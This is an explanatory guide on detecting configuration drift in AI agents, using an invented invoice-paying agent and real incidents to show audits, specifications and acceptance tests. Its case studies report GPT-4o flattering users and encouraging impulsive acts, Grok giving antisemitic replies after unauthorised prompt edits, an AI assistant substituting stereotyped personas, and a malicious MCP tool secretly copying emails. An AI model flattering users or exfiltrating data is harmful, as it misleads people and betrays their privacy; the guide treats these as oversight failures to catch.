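# Configuration drift in AI agents: checking a running agent against its approved specification

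## What an agent's specification is, and what it means to drift from it

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing its actions as it goes. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can update a record, send an email or make a payment. Organisations commonly approve an agent before launch based on a written description of it. The agent then changes as staff adjust it, vendors update the products it relies on, and people find new uses for it. Configuration drift occurs when the running agent's settings differ from the approved ones and no approved change explains the difference. Organisations check for drift, and for changes in what the agent does and what people use it for, in a scheduled comparison called a reconciliation, commonly once a quarter.

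### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but official guidance lists similar parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, communication protocols, controls, and logging. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, and the United States give a shorter list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): a model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and planning workflows.

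Seven parts of a specification matter most when checking an agent. The table describes each part and gives its entry for an invented example, an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices.

| Part | What it is | Entry in the invoice agent's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model that interprets the task and picks the next action | One model snapshot: a fixed, dated version, not a name that the provider can point at a newer one |
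| System prompt | Standing instructions, in ordinary language, on the agent's role and limits | Version 3, word for word |
| Tools | Functions the model can call to act on other systems | Read the invoice mailbox; look up a purchase order; look up a supplier; create a payment |
| Data connections | Sources the agent draws information from | The purchase-order database and the supplier register |
| Permissions | What the agent's account may see, change or execute | Read-only access to both sources; may create payments |
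| Memory | Information the agent carries from one task to the next | None |
| Human oversight | The points at which a person must review or approve, and who that person is | An accounts clerk approves every payment above $1,000 |

Together these settings make up the agent's configuration. The specification records that configuration, as well as what the agent is for (here, paying supplier invoices that match a purchase order), what it must not do, and who owns it. The baseline is the version of the configuration that the approver accepted, and reviewers compare later states with it.

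Usually no single file holds all of this. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for a standard inventory of what an agent can do, points out that an agent's authority is spread across prompt templates, tool registries, access scopes, memory settings, deployment policy and approval rules. Different teams often maintain these, so someone who can see the whole prompt may not be able to see the account permissions, or vice versa.

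The parts of a specification also depend on each other. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a behavioural specification whose meaning depends on the underlying model, so the same prompt may produce different behaviour with a different model. A reviewer who finds the prompt unchanged therefore can't conclude from that alone that the agent's behaviour is unchanged.

### Three kinds of drift

Configuration drift is any change to an agent's settings, large or small, that did not go through approval. Suppose an engineer, during a month-end rush, gives the invoice agent's account write access to the supplier register so that it can correct some misspelt names, then forgets to remove the access. The model, prompt and code are unchanged, but the agent can now alter the bank details to which the company sends money. *AgentRiskBOM* calls this kind of change "agentic authority drift", and its other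 examples include a new tool that can write data, a broader credential, persistent memory and a relaxed approval rule.

Behavioural drift is a change in what the agent does, whether or not its recorded configuration has changed. For example, the vendor of the purchase-order system might change its lookup to return prices without tax. The invoice agent's settings stay the same, but it now holds back invoices that it used to pay, because the totals no longer match. A change to the model can also cause behavioural drift. According to *AI Assurance*, providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update hosted models.

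Scope drift is a change in what people use the agent for, or rely on it for, beyond the approved purpose. Purchasing staff might come to treat a payment by the invoice agent as proof that somebody has vetted the supplier. Neither the configuration nor the behaviour has moved. The agent never vetted anyone, and nobody approved it for that job. (The term is close to "scope creep", which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use for something else, an agent that holds more access than its task requires.)

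All three differ from "model drift" in the older statistical sense, in which a predictive model gets worse because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. A credit-scoring model built in good years may misjudge borrowers in a recession, even though nobody has changed the model. Analysts detect this by watching the incoming data and the error rate, and they often fix it by retraining the model. Changed inputs can also alter an agent's behaviour, so the two ideas overlap. But a monitor for statistical drift isn't normally designed to detect a new write permission, so an organisation that says it monitors for model drift may have no way to catch the engineer's forgotten change.

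### Configuration management and its two audits

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. The United States Department of Defense developed configuration management in the 1950s to keep complicated hardware consistent with its documents, and the practice later spread to software, construction and most other branches of engineering. Without it, the documents stop describing what was built, and engineers have to work out what they have before they can safely change it.

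Four elements of configuration management carry over to agents almost unchanged. A baseline fixes the agreed state. Change control means that somebody evaluates each proposed change and accepts or refuses it before anyone makes it. Status accounting is the running record of the baseline, the approved changes and any known departures. An audit checks that record against the actual system, and there are two kinds of audit.

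A physical configuration audit checks whether an item as built matches its design documents. For a pump, inspectors compare the parts with the drawings. A functional configuration audit checks whether the item performs as its specification requires, so inspectors run the pump and measure the flow. For an agent, the counterpart of the physical audit is exporting the deployed settings and comparing them with the baseline. The counterpart of the functional audit is testing the agent on known cases and examining the records of its work.

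An agent needs both audits, because each finds faults that the other misses. The invoice agent with the altered price lookup would pass the first audit, since all its settings are correct, but fail the second. The agent with the forgotten write access could pass every performance test, because that access doesn't affect how it handles invoices.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports a real case involving a system with a specified roster of six AI personas. After the system moved to a new development environment, three unspecified personas had replaced three of the six. An AI assistant in that environment had apparently written the new personas, several of which paired ethnically coded names with stereotyped roles. The paper concludes that developers must verify that the deployed specification is the intended one, as well as testing behaviour against it. It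 adds that a behavioural measure provides a second check, since an unnoticed substitution should still shift the system's measured profile. That seems right for a crude substitution, but a substitute that behaved much like the original could go undetected.

*KYA* (2026), which describes a software layer for establishing trust in agents, reaches a similar position from the engineering side. Ordinary monitoring tools track an agent's behaviour, not its configuration, so they can miss a one-line edit to the system prompt that changes the agent's policy. *KYA* proposes computing a fingerprint over 18 fields that shape policy, including the prompt, tools, model and access level, and alerting an operator when the fingerprint changes. This is an automated physical audit. It is not designed to detect changes in behaviour on the model provider's side, in the tools' environment, or in the documents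 the agent retrieves, which fall to a functional audit.

Checking human oversight requires both audits. The invoice agent's settings may still require a clerk's approval above $1,000 while payments go out under an emergency bypass. *KYA* records the form of oversight that actually operated each time the agent ran, then flags agents whose declared oversight does not match that history.

### NIST's guidance on monitoring against a baseline

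The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives detailed advice on this kind of checking for ordinary computer systems in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, SP 800-128 (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011; last updated October 2019). The guide is mainly for federal agencies, though any organisation may follow it. It defines a baseline configuration as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed at a given time, and that they may alter only through change control.

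The authors say monitoring has to confirm that the existing configuration is identical to the current approved baseline, and that staff can find every item in the inventory and tie it to the right system. Where possible, staff should also look for components missing from the inventory, such as a router that a technician connected for a test and forgot. The equivalent for an agent is a tool that a developer attached for a trial. Their suggested methods include automated scans, searches of audit logs, integrity checks and reviews of change records. They consider manual collection impractical for most large systems, but they warn about false positives from automated tools and ask organisations to write down what those tools cannot cover and check it by hand.

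The next step is to reconcile the detected changes with the approved ones, and four questions guide it:

- Who made the change?
- Did it happen in a scheduled maintenance window?
- Does it match a change that staff had already detected and approved?
- Does it correspond to an approved change request, a help desk ticket or a product release?

Staff then work out why any unauthorised change occurred. Johnson and colleagues list as possible causes accidents, attacks, mistakes in carrying out a change, people who do not know about change control or think it does not apply to them, and delay between making a change and updating the record. When delay is the cause, the running system is fine and the record needs updating.

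This advice is sound for agents but incomplete. Much like a physical audit, it concentrates on components, settings and security. The closest it comes to a functional audit is a check, after a change goes live, for new vulnerabilities or weakened security controls. That check could miss an agent that starts paying the wrong invoices, because the agent may have no security problem.

NIST has begun work on guidance for AI agents that builds on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue already includes controls for baselines, change control, settings and component inventories. An overlay adapts it to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them and add guidance on how to apply them. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together.

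Neither has appeared. The 20 October 2026 version of NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists both as proposed use cases. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different use case, in January 2026. The October update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, to follow an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, an organisation that wants to use NIST's controls on an agent has to adapt them itself.

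### Reconciliation, and why approval at launch cannot replace it

Reconciliation is a scheduled, three-step comparison of an agent's specification, deployed configuration and observed behaviour, in which reviewers explain and resolve every difference.

1. Compare. Reviewers set the approved description beside the agent's actual settings and its recent conduct, and list each mismatch. For the invoice agent, the list includes write access to the supplier register.
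2. Explain. They find out who made each change, when, why and on whose authority. A help desk ticket shows that the engineer granted the access at month-end. Nobody approved it.
3. Resolve. They return the agent to its baseline (restoration), correct the specification to match an acceptable change (record update), or ask whoever holds the authority for a new decision (re-approval). The last is the route for a material change, one large enough to undermine the grounds of the original approval.

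The explanation matters even when the resolution looks obvious. If reviewers remove the write access while the agent's owners still have misspelt supplier names to correct every month, somebody will probably grant it again. An explanation alone is not enough, because the ticket explains why the agent has the access but leaves it in place.

Approval at launch cannot detect drift because it covers one configuration on one day, however carefully that configuration was tested. IMDA regards pre-launch tests as a useful baseline that needs to be combined with continued monitoring, because agents adapt to live conditions and some failures emerge only over time, especially when several agents work together. Change control helps, but it governs only the changes that people submit to it.

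The six cyber agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owner grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when the agent is first deployed. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's own identity. The permissions may not have drifted, since they were too broad from the start, but other systems came to trust the agent more. A reviewer who compared only the settings with the baseline would have found nothing wrong. This is a reason to compare the agent's use and behaviour too, and to let a review question the baseline itself.

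Even if nobody changes an agent, it will not stay as approved for long. Providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance*. If the invoice agent's model snapshot was released six months before approval, the company has six to twelve months before it must run the agent on a model the approver never considered.

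## Writing a specification that a running agent can be checked against

A line in a specification helps a reviewer only if evidence from the live system could prove it wrong. For example, a reviewer can't use "The agent uses a leading AI model" to detect a change of model, because the line stays true when one leading model replaces another. Naming the exact model snapshot lets the reviewer detect the change.

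### The fields and the evidence for each

The table gives the full specification of the invented invoice agent. The company's first outline let the agent create payments. In the version the finance director approved, the agent can only draft them, and the payment system releases the money. The purchase-order lookup now also returns the supplier's record, so a separate supplier lookup is unnecessary. The agent has also gained a tool for emailing suppliers.

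| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Evidence from the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and draft the payments | A sample of logged tasks, each of which should start with an invoice and end in a draft, a query or a hold |
| Excluded uses | Vetting suppliers; changing bank details; releasing payments | Logged requests for these; interviews with staff who rely on the agent's output |
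| Model | One pinned snapshot, by its full identifier | The identifier in the deployed settings and in records of calls to the provider |
| System prompt | Version 3, word for word | The text exported from the live agent |
| Tools and permitted operations | Read invoice (read only); look up purchase order (read only); draft payment (create drafts only); email supplier (only to the address on the register) | The deployed tool list, the account's permissions and the logged tool calls |
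| Data sources | The supplier register and the purchase-order database, nothing else | Configured connections; resources named in access logs |
| Sensitivity limit | Records labelled Internal or Confidential, never Restricted | Labels on the records the agent opened |
| Allowed actions | Draft a payment against a matched order; email a supplier about a mismatch | Entries under the agent's account in the payment and mail systems |
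| Volume limits | 200 drafts and 50 emails a day | Daily counts from the same two systems |
| Memory | None | Any storage attached to the agent |
| Oversight mode | An accounts clerk approves every payment above $1,000 before release; the payment system releases smaller ones automatically | Names and times of approvals, set against release times |
| Owner | The accounts payable manager, by name | The staff directory and the manager's own confirmation |
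| Approver and approval date | The finance director, 1 July 2026 | The signed approval, attached to this exact version |

Checking many of these fields requires evidence from both settings and logs. The payment system's permissions show whether the agent's account can release a payment, and the payment log shows whether it ever has.

Purpose is the hardest field to check because no setting contains it. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, includes an item on whether a newcomer could tell from the documentation what the agent does, who it is for, what it takes in and what it produces. It rates that item low severity and a statement of the agent's limits or forbidden uses medium severity. That ranking suits a reviewer, because recognising a forbidden use is easier than deciding whether an unusual request still counts as "matching invoices". But some forbidden uses leave no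 trace in the agent's own log. For example, a reviewer would have to ask purchasing staff to find out that they rely on the agent for vetting.

The tools field should list operations as well as names, because a tool called "draft payment" might connect through an account that can also release payments. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners wanted a standard card for each agent, with its owner, the tools and systems it interacts with, its expected behaviours and its level of autonomy. They also wanted evidence of least privilege, which means that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs and has not inherited a human user's broad access. For the invoice agent, that evidence is a permissions export for an account that nobody else uses. If the agent ran under a clerk's login, it would have all the clerk's access, and the logs would mix its actions with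 the clerk's.

The owner field can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent. *Maintenance and drift*, a guide to maintaining deployed agents, tells reviewers to confirm that the named owner still holds the role. If the owner has left and nobody has accepted the role within 60 days, the guide calls for a formal decision on whether to retire the agent, because nobody can authorise changes or accept the risk of its outputs.

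A field marked "None" is clearer than a blank one. If the memory field were blank and a reviewer found stored notes, the reviewer couldn't tell whether somebody had added the memory later or the author had forgotten to mention it. *KYA* applies similar reasoning in its risk score, which gives an unknown input source more weight (10 points) than a declared outside interface (8 points).

### Two published field lists

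*KYA* and a playbook for financial firms each publish a list of what to record, and the lists overlap surprisingly little.

The fingerprint in *KYA* covers 18 fields by the paper's own count, but the printed list has 19 names:

- Identity and origin: the agent's key, name and description, the agent it extends, and its provenance (for example, built in or from a marketplace)
- Model and instructions: the system prompt, the model, and a trust class for the model
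- Tools: permitted tools, denied tools, and security capabilities such as running code
- Authority: access level, whether the agent can override or revert decisions, which agents it can delegate to, and the roles it requires
- Oversight: the form of human involvement
- Data and law: data classes and the regulations that apply

The list leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment metadata so that the same definition always produces the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint covered a count of invoices processed, it would change with every invoice, and operators would soon ignore the alerts.

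The FSI-AgentGov playbook takes a different approach in *Spec: Scope Creep Detection*, which cites concerns from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, about agents acting beyond their intended scope. It requires a baseline with five parts for each governed agent:

1. Tools: the allowed connectors and tools, with the operations permitted on each (read, write or execute)
2. Data: the allowed sites, libraries, folders and database tables
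3. Sensitivity labels: the allowed and prohibited classes of information
4. Actions: the allowed categories, from reading and drafting to notifying and executing, with every "execute" action listed individually and given limits
5. Volume and timing: maximum actions per minute and notifications per hour, and business-hours rules where needed

The playbook's strength is that it ties the baseline to existing log fields. Audit records in Microsoft Purview, a compliance product, include the agent's identifier and version, the address of each resource it opened, the action it took and the resource's sensitivity label. A reviewer can check whether the agent opened any sites that aren't on the allowed list.

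*KYA* mostly records how the agent is defined, while FSI-AgentGov records what the agent may access and how much it may do. Deleting a sentence from the invoice agent's prompt would change *KYA*'s fingerprint. None of the five parts of the FSI-AgentGov baseline covers the prompt. The playbook calls for escalation when a new agent version appears in the logs without an approved change ticket, but this would catch the deletion only if editing the prompt produces a new version number. If an existing tool were pointed at a second database holding the same class of data, the playbook's data list would expose the change. *KYA*'s fingerprint might not, because it covers classes of data and has no field for individual sources.

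A specification therefore needs the fields from both lists, plus the excluded uses, the approver and the approval date, which neither list includes. The approval date can be stored with a fingerprint without being part of it, because it describes the decision and not the agent.

### Rewriting a vague clause

If the invoice agent's purpose had read "assists with payments", it would have covered drafting a payment, releasing one, correcting a supplier's bank details and chasing a late credit note, so no log entry could show that the agent had departed from it.

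*Writing policies in natural language*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows how to repair such clauses by specifying who may act, what they may do and under what conditions. One of its examples replaces "when the amount is reasonable" with "when the amount is less than $10,000". For rules that depend on counts or past events, AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds questions about whether the rule covers attempts or only successes, what period it covers, whether a limit of three transfers applies to each caller or to each account, and whether that limit means "more than three" or "at least three".

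With those questions answered, the clause becomes:

> The invoice agent, using its own account, may draft a payment when the supplier, currency and total on an invoice match an open purchase order. It may not release a payment or change a supplier's record. It may attempt at most 200 drafts in a calendar day, counted across all sessions. An accounts clerk must approve each payment above $1,000 before the payment system releases it, and each approval covers one payment only.

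A reviewer can now list every payment above $1,000 released during the quarter and look for an earlier approval of that same payment. Any payment without one breaches the specification.

Boundaries and units need the same care. A sample refund rule from AWS permits amounts below 1,000, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $1,000. The invoice agent's clause lets a payment of exactly $1,000 through without a clerk. If someone copied the sample rule to decide which payments can skip the clerk, it would differ from the clause only for payments of exactly $1,000. AWS also says that amounts in the document and the tool must use the same units. If the payment tool uses cents, a threshold of 1000 sends every payment above $10 to a clerk.

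When clauses are this precise, software can enforce some of them while the agent runs. In one of AWS's examples, a refund above $500 goes through only if a supervisor approved it within the previous 30 minutes. The rule checks that the charge numbers match, so nobody can use an approval for one charge to refund another.

Other clauses are hard to enforce automatically. AWS gives the example of a rule that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, which names no action to permit or deny. AWS assigns it to the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. The invoice agent's daily limit is precise but also hard to enforce, because according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, limits of this kind count events within one session and restart with each new session. The company would have to count drafts in the payment system instead. Marking each clause in the specification as enforced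 automatically or checked at review would help keep people from assuming that software enforces a limit it can't track.

### Pinned snapshot or floating model name

The alternative to a pinned snapshot is a floating name, which the provider can point at a newer model. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI updated `chat-latest`, its name for the latest model available in ChatGPT, but recommended the GPT-6 family for production use. An agent configured to use `chat-latest` would have switched models that day without any change to its settings.

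A model name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is a pinned snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every Claude model ID is a pinned snapshot, and undated IDs such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` don't move to newer models. Yet the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra` under "snapshots and aliases", so it is unclear which of the two it is. The author of a specification should look up each name in the provider's documentation, ask the provider if that doesn't settle it, and record the answer.

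A drawback of pinning is that snapshots expire. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that access to four dated GPT-5 snapshots ends on 10 December 2026. The customer runs one of them in production and asks whether the undated name will keep working. Recording the retirement date next to the snapshot gives the owner time to test a replacement and seek approval.

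A floating name saves that work and may bring improvements sooner, which could justify using one for an agent that only summarises public documents. It is a poor choice for an agent that drafts payments, because the approver relied on tests of a particular model. If an organisation chooses a floating name, it should record that in the specification and run tests often enough to detect when the model changes.

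### Prose, code or both

Software needs structured fields to compare a running agent exactly with its specification, but most approvers read prose. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) argues for structure because scattered rules are prone to drift and ambiguity. A policy card gathers the rules in one file with a version number and an owner. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and whether to allow, deny or escalate the action. Any exception must include an approver, a justification and a time limit.

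That last requirement would have helped with the engineer's forgotten write access. If the access had been recorded as a three-day exception, a reviewer or a script could have checked its end date.

Mavračić says that version numbers and automated validation prevent silent drift. But the validator checks only the card itself, for example that its expiry date does not fall before its start date. A card can therefore pass validation even if the agent has changed since the card was written. Silent drift remains possible unless the card controls what the agent can do or somebody compares the card with the running agent.

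Some designs build the agent from its specification. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from Oracle in which developers define an agent once, in a structured file, and run it on several agent frameworks. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system in which an agent gets its capabilities only from a manifest, a file declaring its inputs, outputs, tools and network limits. The agent has no interface for calling a tool that is missing from the manifest. That would rule out many undeclared tools, but someone could still edit the manifest without approval, so a reviewer would need to compare it with the approved copy.

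Most organisations can get part of this benefit by storing the baseline as code. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends infrastructure as code, in which engineers describe systems in version-controlled files and deployment software builds them from those files. AWS warns that drift detection has nothing to compare against if the approved baseline is kept in a wiki. Prompts, guardrail settings, tool permissions and decision boundaries don't always fit in such version-controlled files, so AWS puts them in a separate versioned store with strict access controls, and requires a documented reason and a sign-off before anyone changes them in production. AWS names its own products for each step, but the method works with any version-control system.

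The specification needs prose as well as code. The finance director needs to read what the invoice agent is for, what it must not do and why $1,000 is the right threshold, which are hard to explain in a settings file. A short prose document should therefore point to one exact version of the settings. One simple way to make the link, used by the open-source package *veldt-kya*, is to compute a fingerprint when the agent is registered and store it for later comparison.

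Keeping two files creates the risk that they disagree. GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026), a draft standard for its agent workflows, addresses a similar problem. Developers write a workflow in a readable file and then compile it into a "lock" file. If somebody edits the readable file and forgets to recompile, a hash of its settings shows that the lock file is out of date. An organisation could likewise generate the specification's settings table from the stored code instead of typing the settings twice.

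### How much detail to include

A specification with too little detail hides drift. If the invoice agent's specification had listed its data only as "finance data", a new connection to payroll would have matched it. Too much detail causes false alarms that make real drift hard to notice. A specification that fixed the agent's server name or its exact number of daily drafts would differ from the live system almost every day.

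A workable rule is to include a detail in the specification only if changing it could have changed the approver's decision. The model, prompt, tools, data sources and approval threshold all qualify and need exact entries. Volume also qualifies, but it varies naturally, so it needs a limit instead of a fixed figure. Server names and running totals can be left out.

Exact comparison still raises occasional false alarms. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes its fingerprint, just as deleting "never" does. The false alarms are worth accepting because a reviewer can read the altered line in seconds, and software can't reliably identify which edits are harmless. Organisations can also approve routine changes in advance through a change envelope.

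FSI-AgentGov limits false alarms by treating boundaries and patterns differently. Using an unlisted tool, opening an unlisted site or touching a prohibited label is a "hard" signal and triggers escalation immediately. Activity at three times the weekly median is a "soft" signal, and under the playbook a person should review soft signals before anyone escalates enforcement. An author can make the same distinction in the specification by marking each limit as either a boundary the agent must never cross or a range outside which its activity should be reviewed.

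### Attaching acceptance tests

Some requirements are easier to show than to describe. An acceptance test gives the agent a known case and states the correct result, and the approver can make approval conditional on passing. For the invoice agent, the set might include these cases:

- A matched invoice for exactly $1,000 produces a draft that the payment system releases without a clerk.
- A matched invoice for $1,000.01 produces a draft that waits for a clerk.
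- An invoice with bank details that differ from the register produces no draft.
- An email asking the agent to update a supplier's address produces no change to the register.
- A direct attempt to edit the register through the agent's account fails, and the attempt appears in the log.

The last two cases test different safeguards. The agent might decline the email because of its prompt while its account still has write access, so the test of the account has to bypass the model. FSI-AgentGov requires negative tests of this sort, in which testers try to reach an unlisted site, a prohibited connector and a prohibited class of data. It also requires a check that new access raises no alert after the change has been approved and the baseline updated.

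The tests belong in the same versioned store as the specification, with the results from the day of approval. An agent may handle the same case differently from one run to the next, so the specification should also state how many times to run each case and how many passes are enough. Without the original results, a reviewer who sees 46 passes out of 50 can't tell whether the agent has got worse.

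### When the specification is wrong

An agent can match its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing. *Maintenance and drift* calls one cause "specification drift". A team's needs change but the document doesn't, so the test suite and the agent's behaviour both reflect the old needs.

Suppose a company lowers its threshold for human approval of payments to $500 after a fraud, and nobody tells the invoice agent's owner. The agent's drafts for $800 still go out without a clerk's approval. The settings match the baseline and every acceptance test passes, so a reviewer who checks only those would report no differences.

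The remedy is to record where each limit came from. If the oversight entry cites the company's payments policy and its version, a reviewer can see whether the policy has since changed. Mavračić's policy cards support this with a section for applicable policies and optional dates for the last review and for expiry. Staff behaviour can also suggest that a limit is wrong, since clerks who have started checking $800 payments by hand may know something that the specification's author didn't.

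In the opposite case, an engineer hears about the new policy and sets the threshold to $500 without telling anyone. Comparing the agent with its specification now shows configuration drift, although the agent is following company policy and the specification is outdated. Restoring the baseline would bring back the $1,000 limit the company abandoned.

Reviewers who question the document should not be allowed to rewrite it to match what they find, because then no unauthorised change would count as drift. In this example, the reviewer should leave the $500 limit in place, record that nobody approved it, and take the corrected threshold to the finance director, whose approval relied on the old one.

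## How agents come to differ from their specifications

The engineer set the invoice agent's threshold to $500 by hand, in the agent's own settings. But much of what an agent runs on belongs to other people, so a tool supplier, a model provider or a group of users can change the agent without opening its settings. The best public accounts of such changes come from makers of chatbots and coding assistants, who published explanations after users complained. A company's internal agent has much the same parts and can change in the same ways.

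### Direct edits to prompts and settings

The model reads the system prompt with every request, so an edit takes effect almost at once. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changing the prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update.

Hansen was talking about Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies to posts on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

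xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, promising extra checks on employees' edits and setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team. In July the instructions changed again, by a different path. An update to code upstream of the bot brought back a set of instructions that xAI had already deprecated, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok began producing antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff had to run experiments on the instructions to find out which lines were responsible.

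The July case is more useful to a reviewer. Code often assembles a prompt from several pieces when the agent runs, so the main prompt file can look correct while the model receives something else. The invoice agent's specification therefore requires the prompt text exported from the live agent.

Vendors also edit prompts and settings in their own products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such changes to its coding agent in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen, and the agent did only slightly worse at medium in internal tests. Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic had explained the change in the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most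 users stayed on the new default until it was reversed on 7 April.

The other change was an instruction Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Two models then scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

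Customers hadn't edited anything in either case. The vendor decides what a setting left at "default" means, just as it decides which model a floating name refers to. The specification should give the actual value, and the agent's settings should fix it wherever the product allows. Customers can rarely do the same for a vendor's built-in prompt. Anthropic says its API, the interface through which customers' own software calls the model, was unaffected, so a company building its agent directly on the API would have avoided both changes.

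### Tools that suppliers change

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server provides tools with names, descriptions and inputs, and its supplier can release a new version at any time. If the agent always takes the latest version, its tools can change without approval from anyone in the organisation.

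In September 2025, Koi Security warned about `postmark-mcp`, a server falsely presented as a product of the email delivery service Postmark. According to Postmark, an impostor built trust over 15 versions, then used version 1.0.16 to secretly copy users' emails to an outside server. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported that the change took one line of code and that people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week.

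Tests of an earlier version would probably have shown the tool working properly. If the invoice agent had used this tool, its own log might have shown each email going to the address on the supplier register, as the specification requires. The hidden copy would have appeared in the mail system's records, however, and Postmark advised affected users to check their email logs.

Suppliers acting in good faith can also change what a tool does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server. If a request to create a code repository gives only the repository's name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. The newer default is safer, but an engineer who goes back to version 1.3 to fix another fault would make new repositories public again. The tool's description changed along with this default, but the paper also finds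 pairs of releases that handle the same request differently even though the relevant descriptions match. Comparing descriptions therefore isn't enough to detect every change in what a tool does.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that between the first and latest versions of the servers it studied, suppliers modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated 22.1%. Some modifications only reword a description, which may be harmless, but the model uses descriptions to choose between tools. The study also found that the share of remote servers still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

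A tool that stops working is easy to notice. *Maintenance and drift* describes this kind of change as often abrupt, with an agent failing on the day a supplier retires an old interface. A change is more likely to go unnoticed until a quarterly review if every call still succeeds. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) points out that a vendor may add features nobody considered in the original review, or widen its access to customer information, and that existing contracts may not require it to give customers adequate notice.

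### A provider replaces the model behind a name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

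OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

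This was one of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI didn't announce it proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model's name remained "GPT-4o" throughout, so a customer who checked only the name would not have detected the updates.

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found marked differences on some tasks. More recent studies monitor many models continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. All but three of these were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them.

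Most of these remain suspicions, because the method detects a change in the output without revealing its cause. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and Together AI's public changelog confirms the cause of one. On 29 January the company redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model, `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, even though the original name included a version number. The eight changes don't give a rate for the whole market, because the study monitored only endpoints on which its method worked.

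Pinning a snapshot prevents a planned replacement but not a fault in how the provider runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

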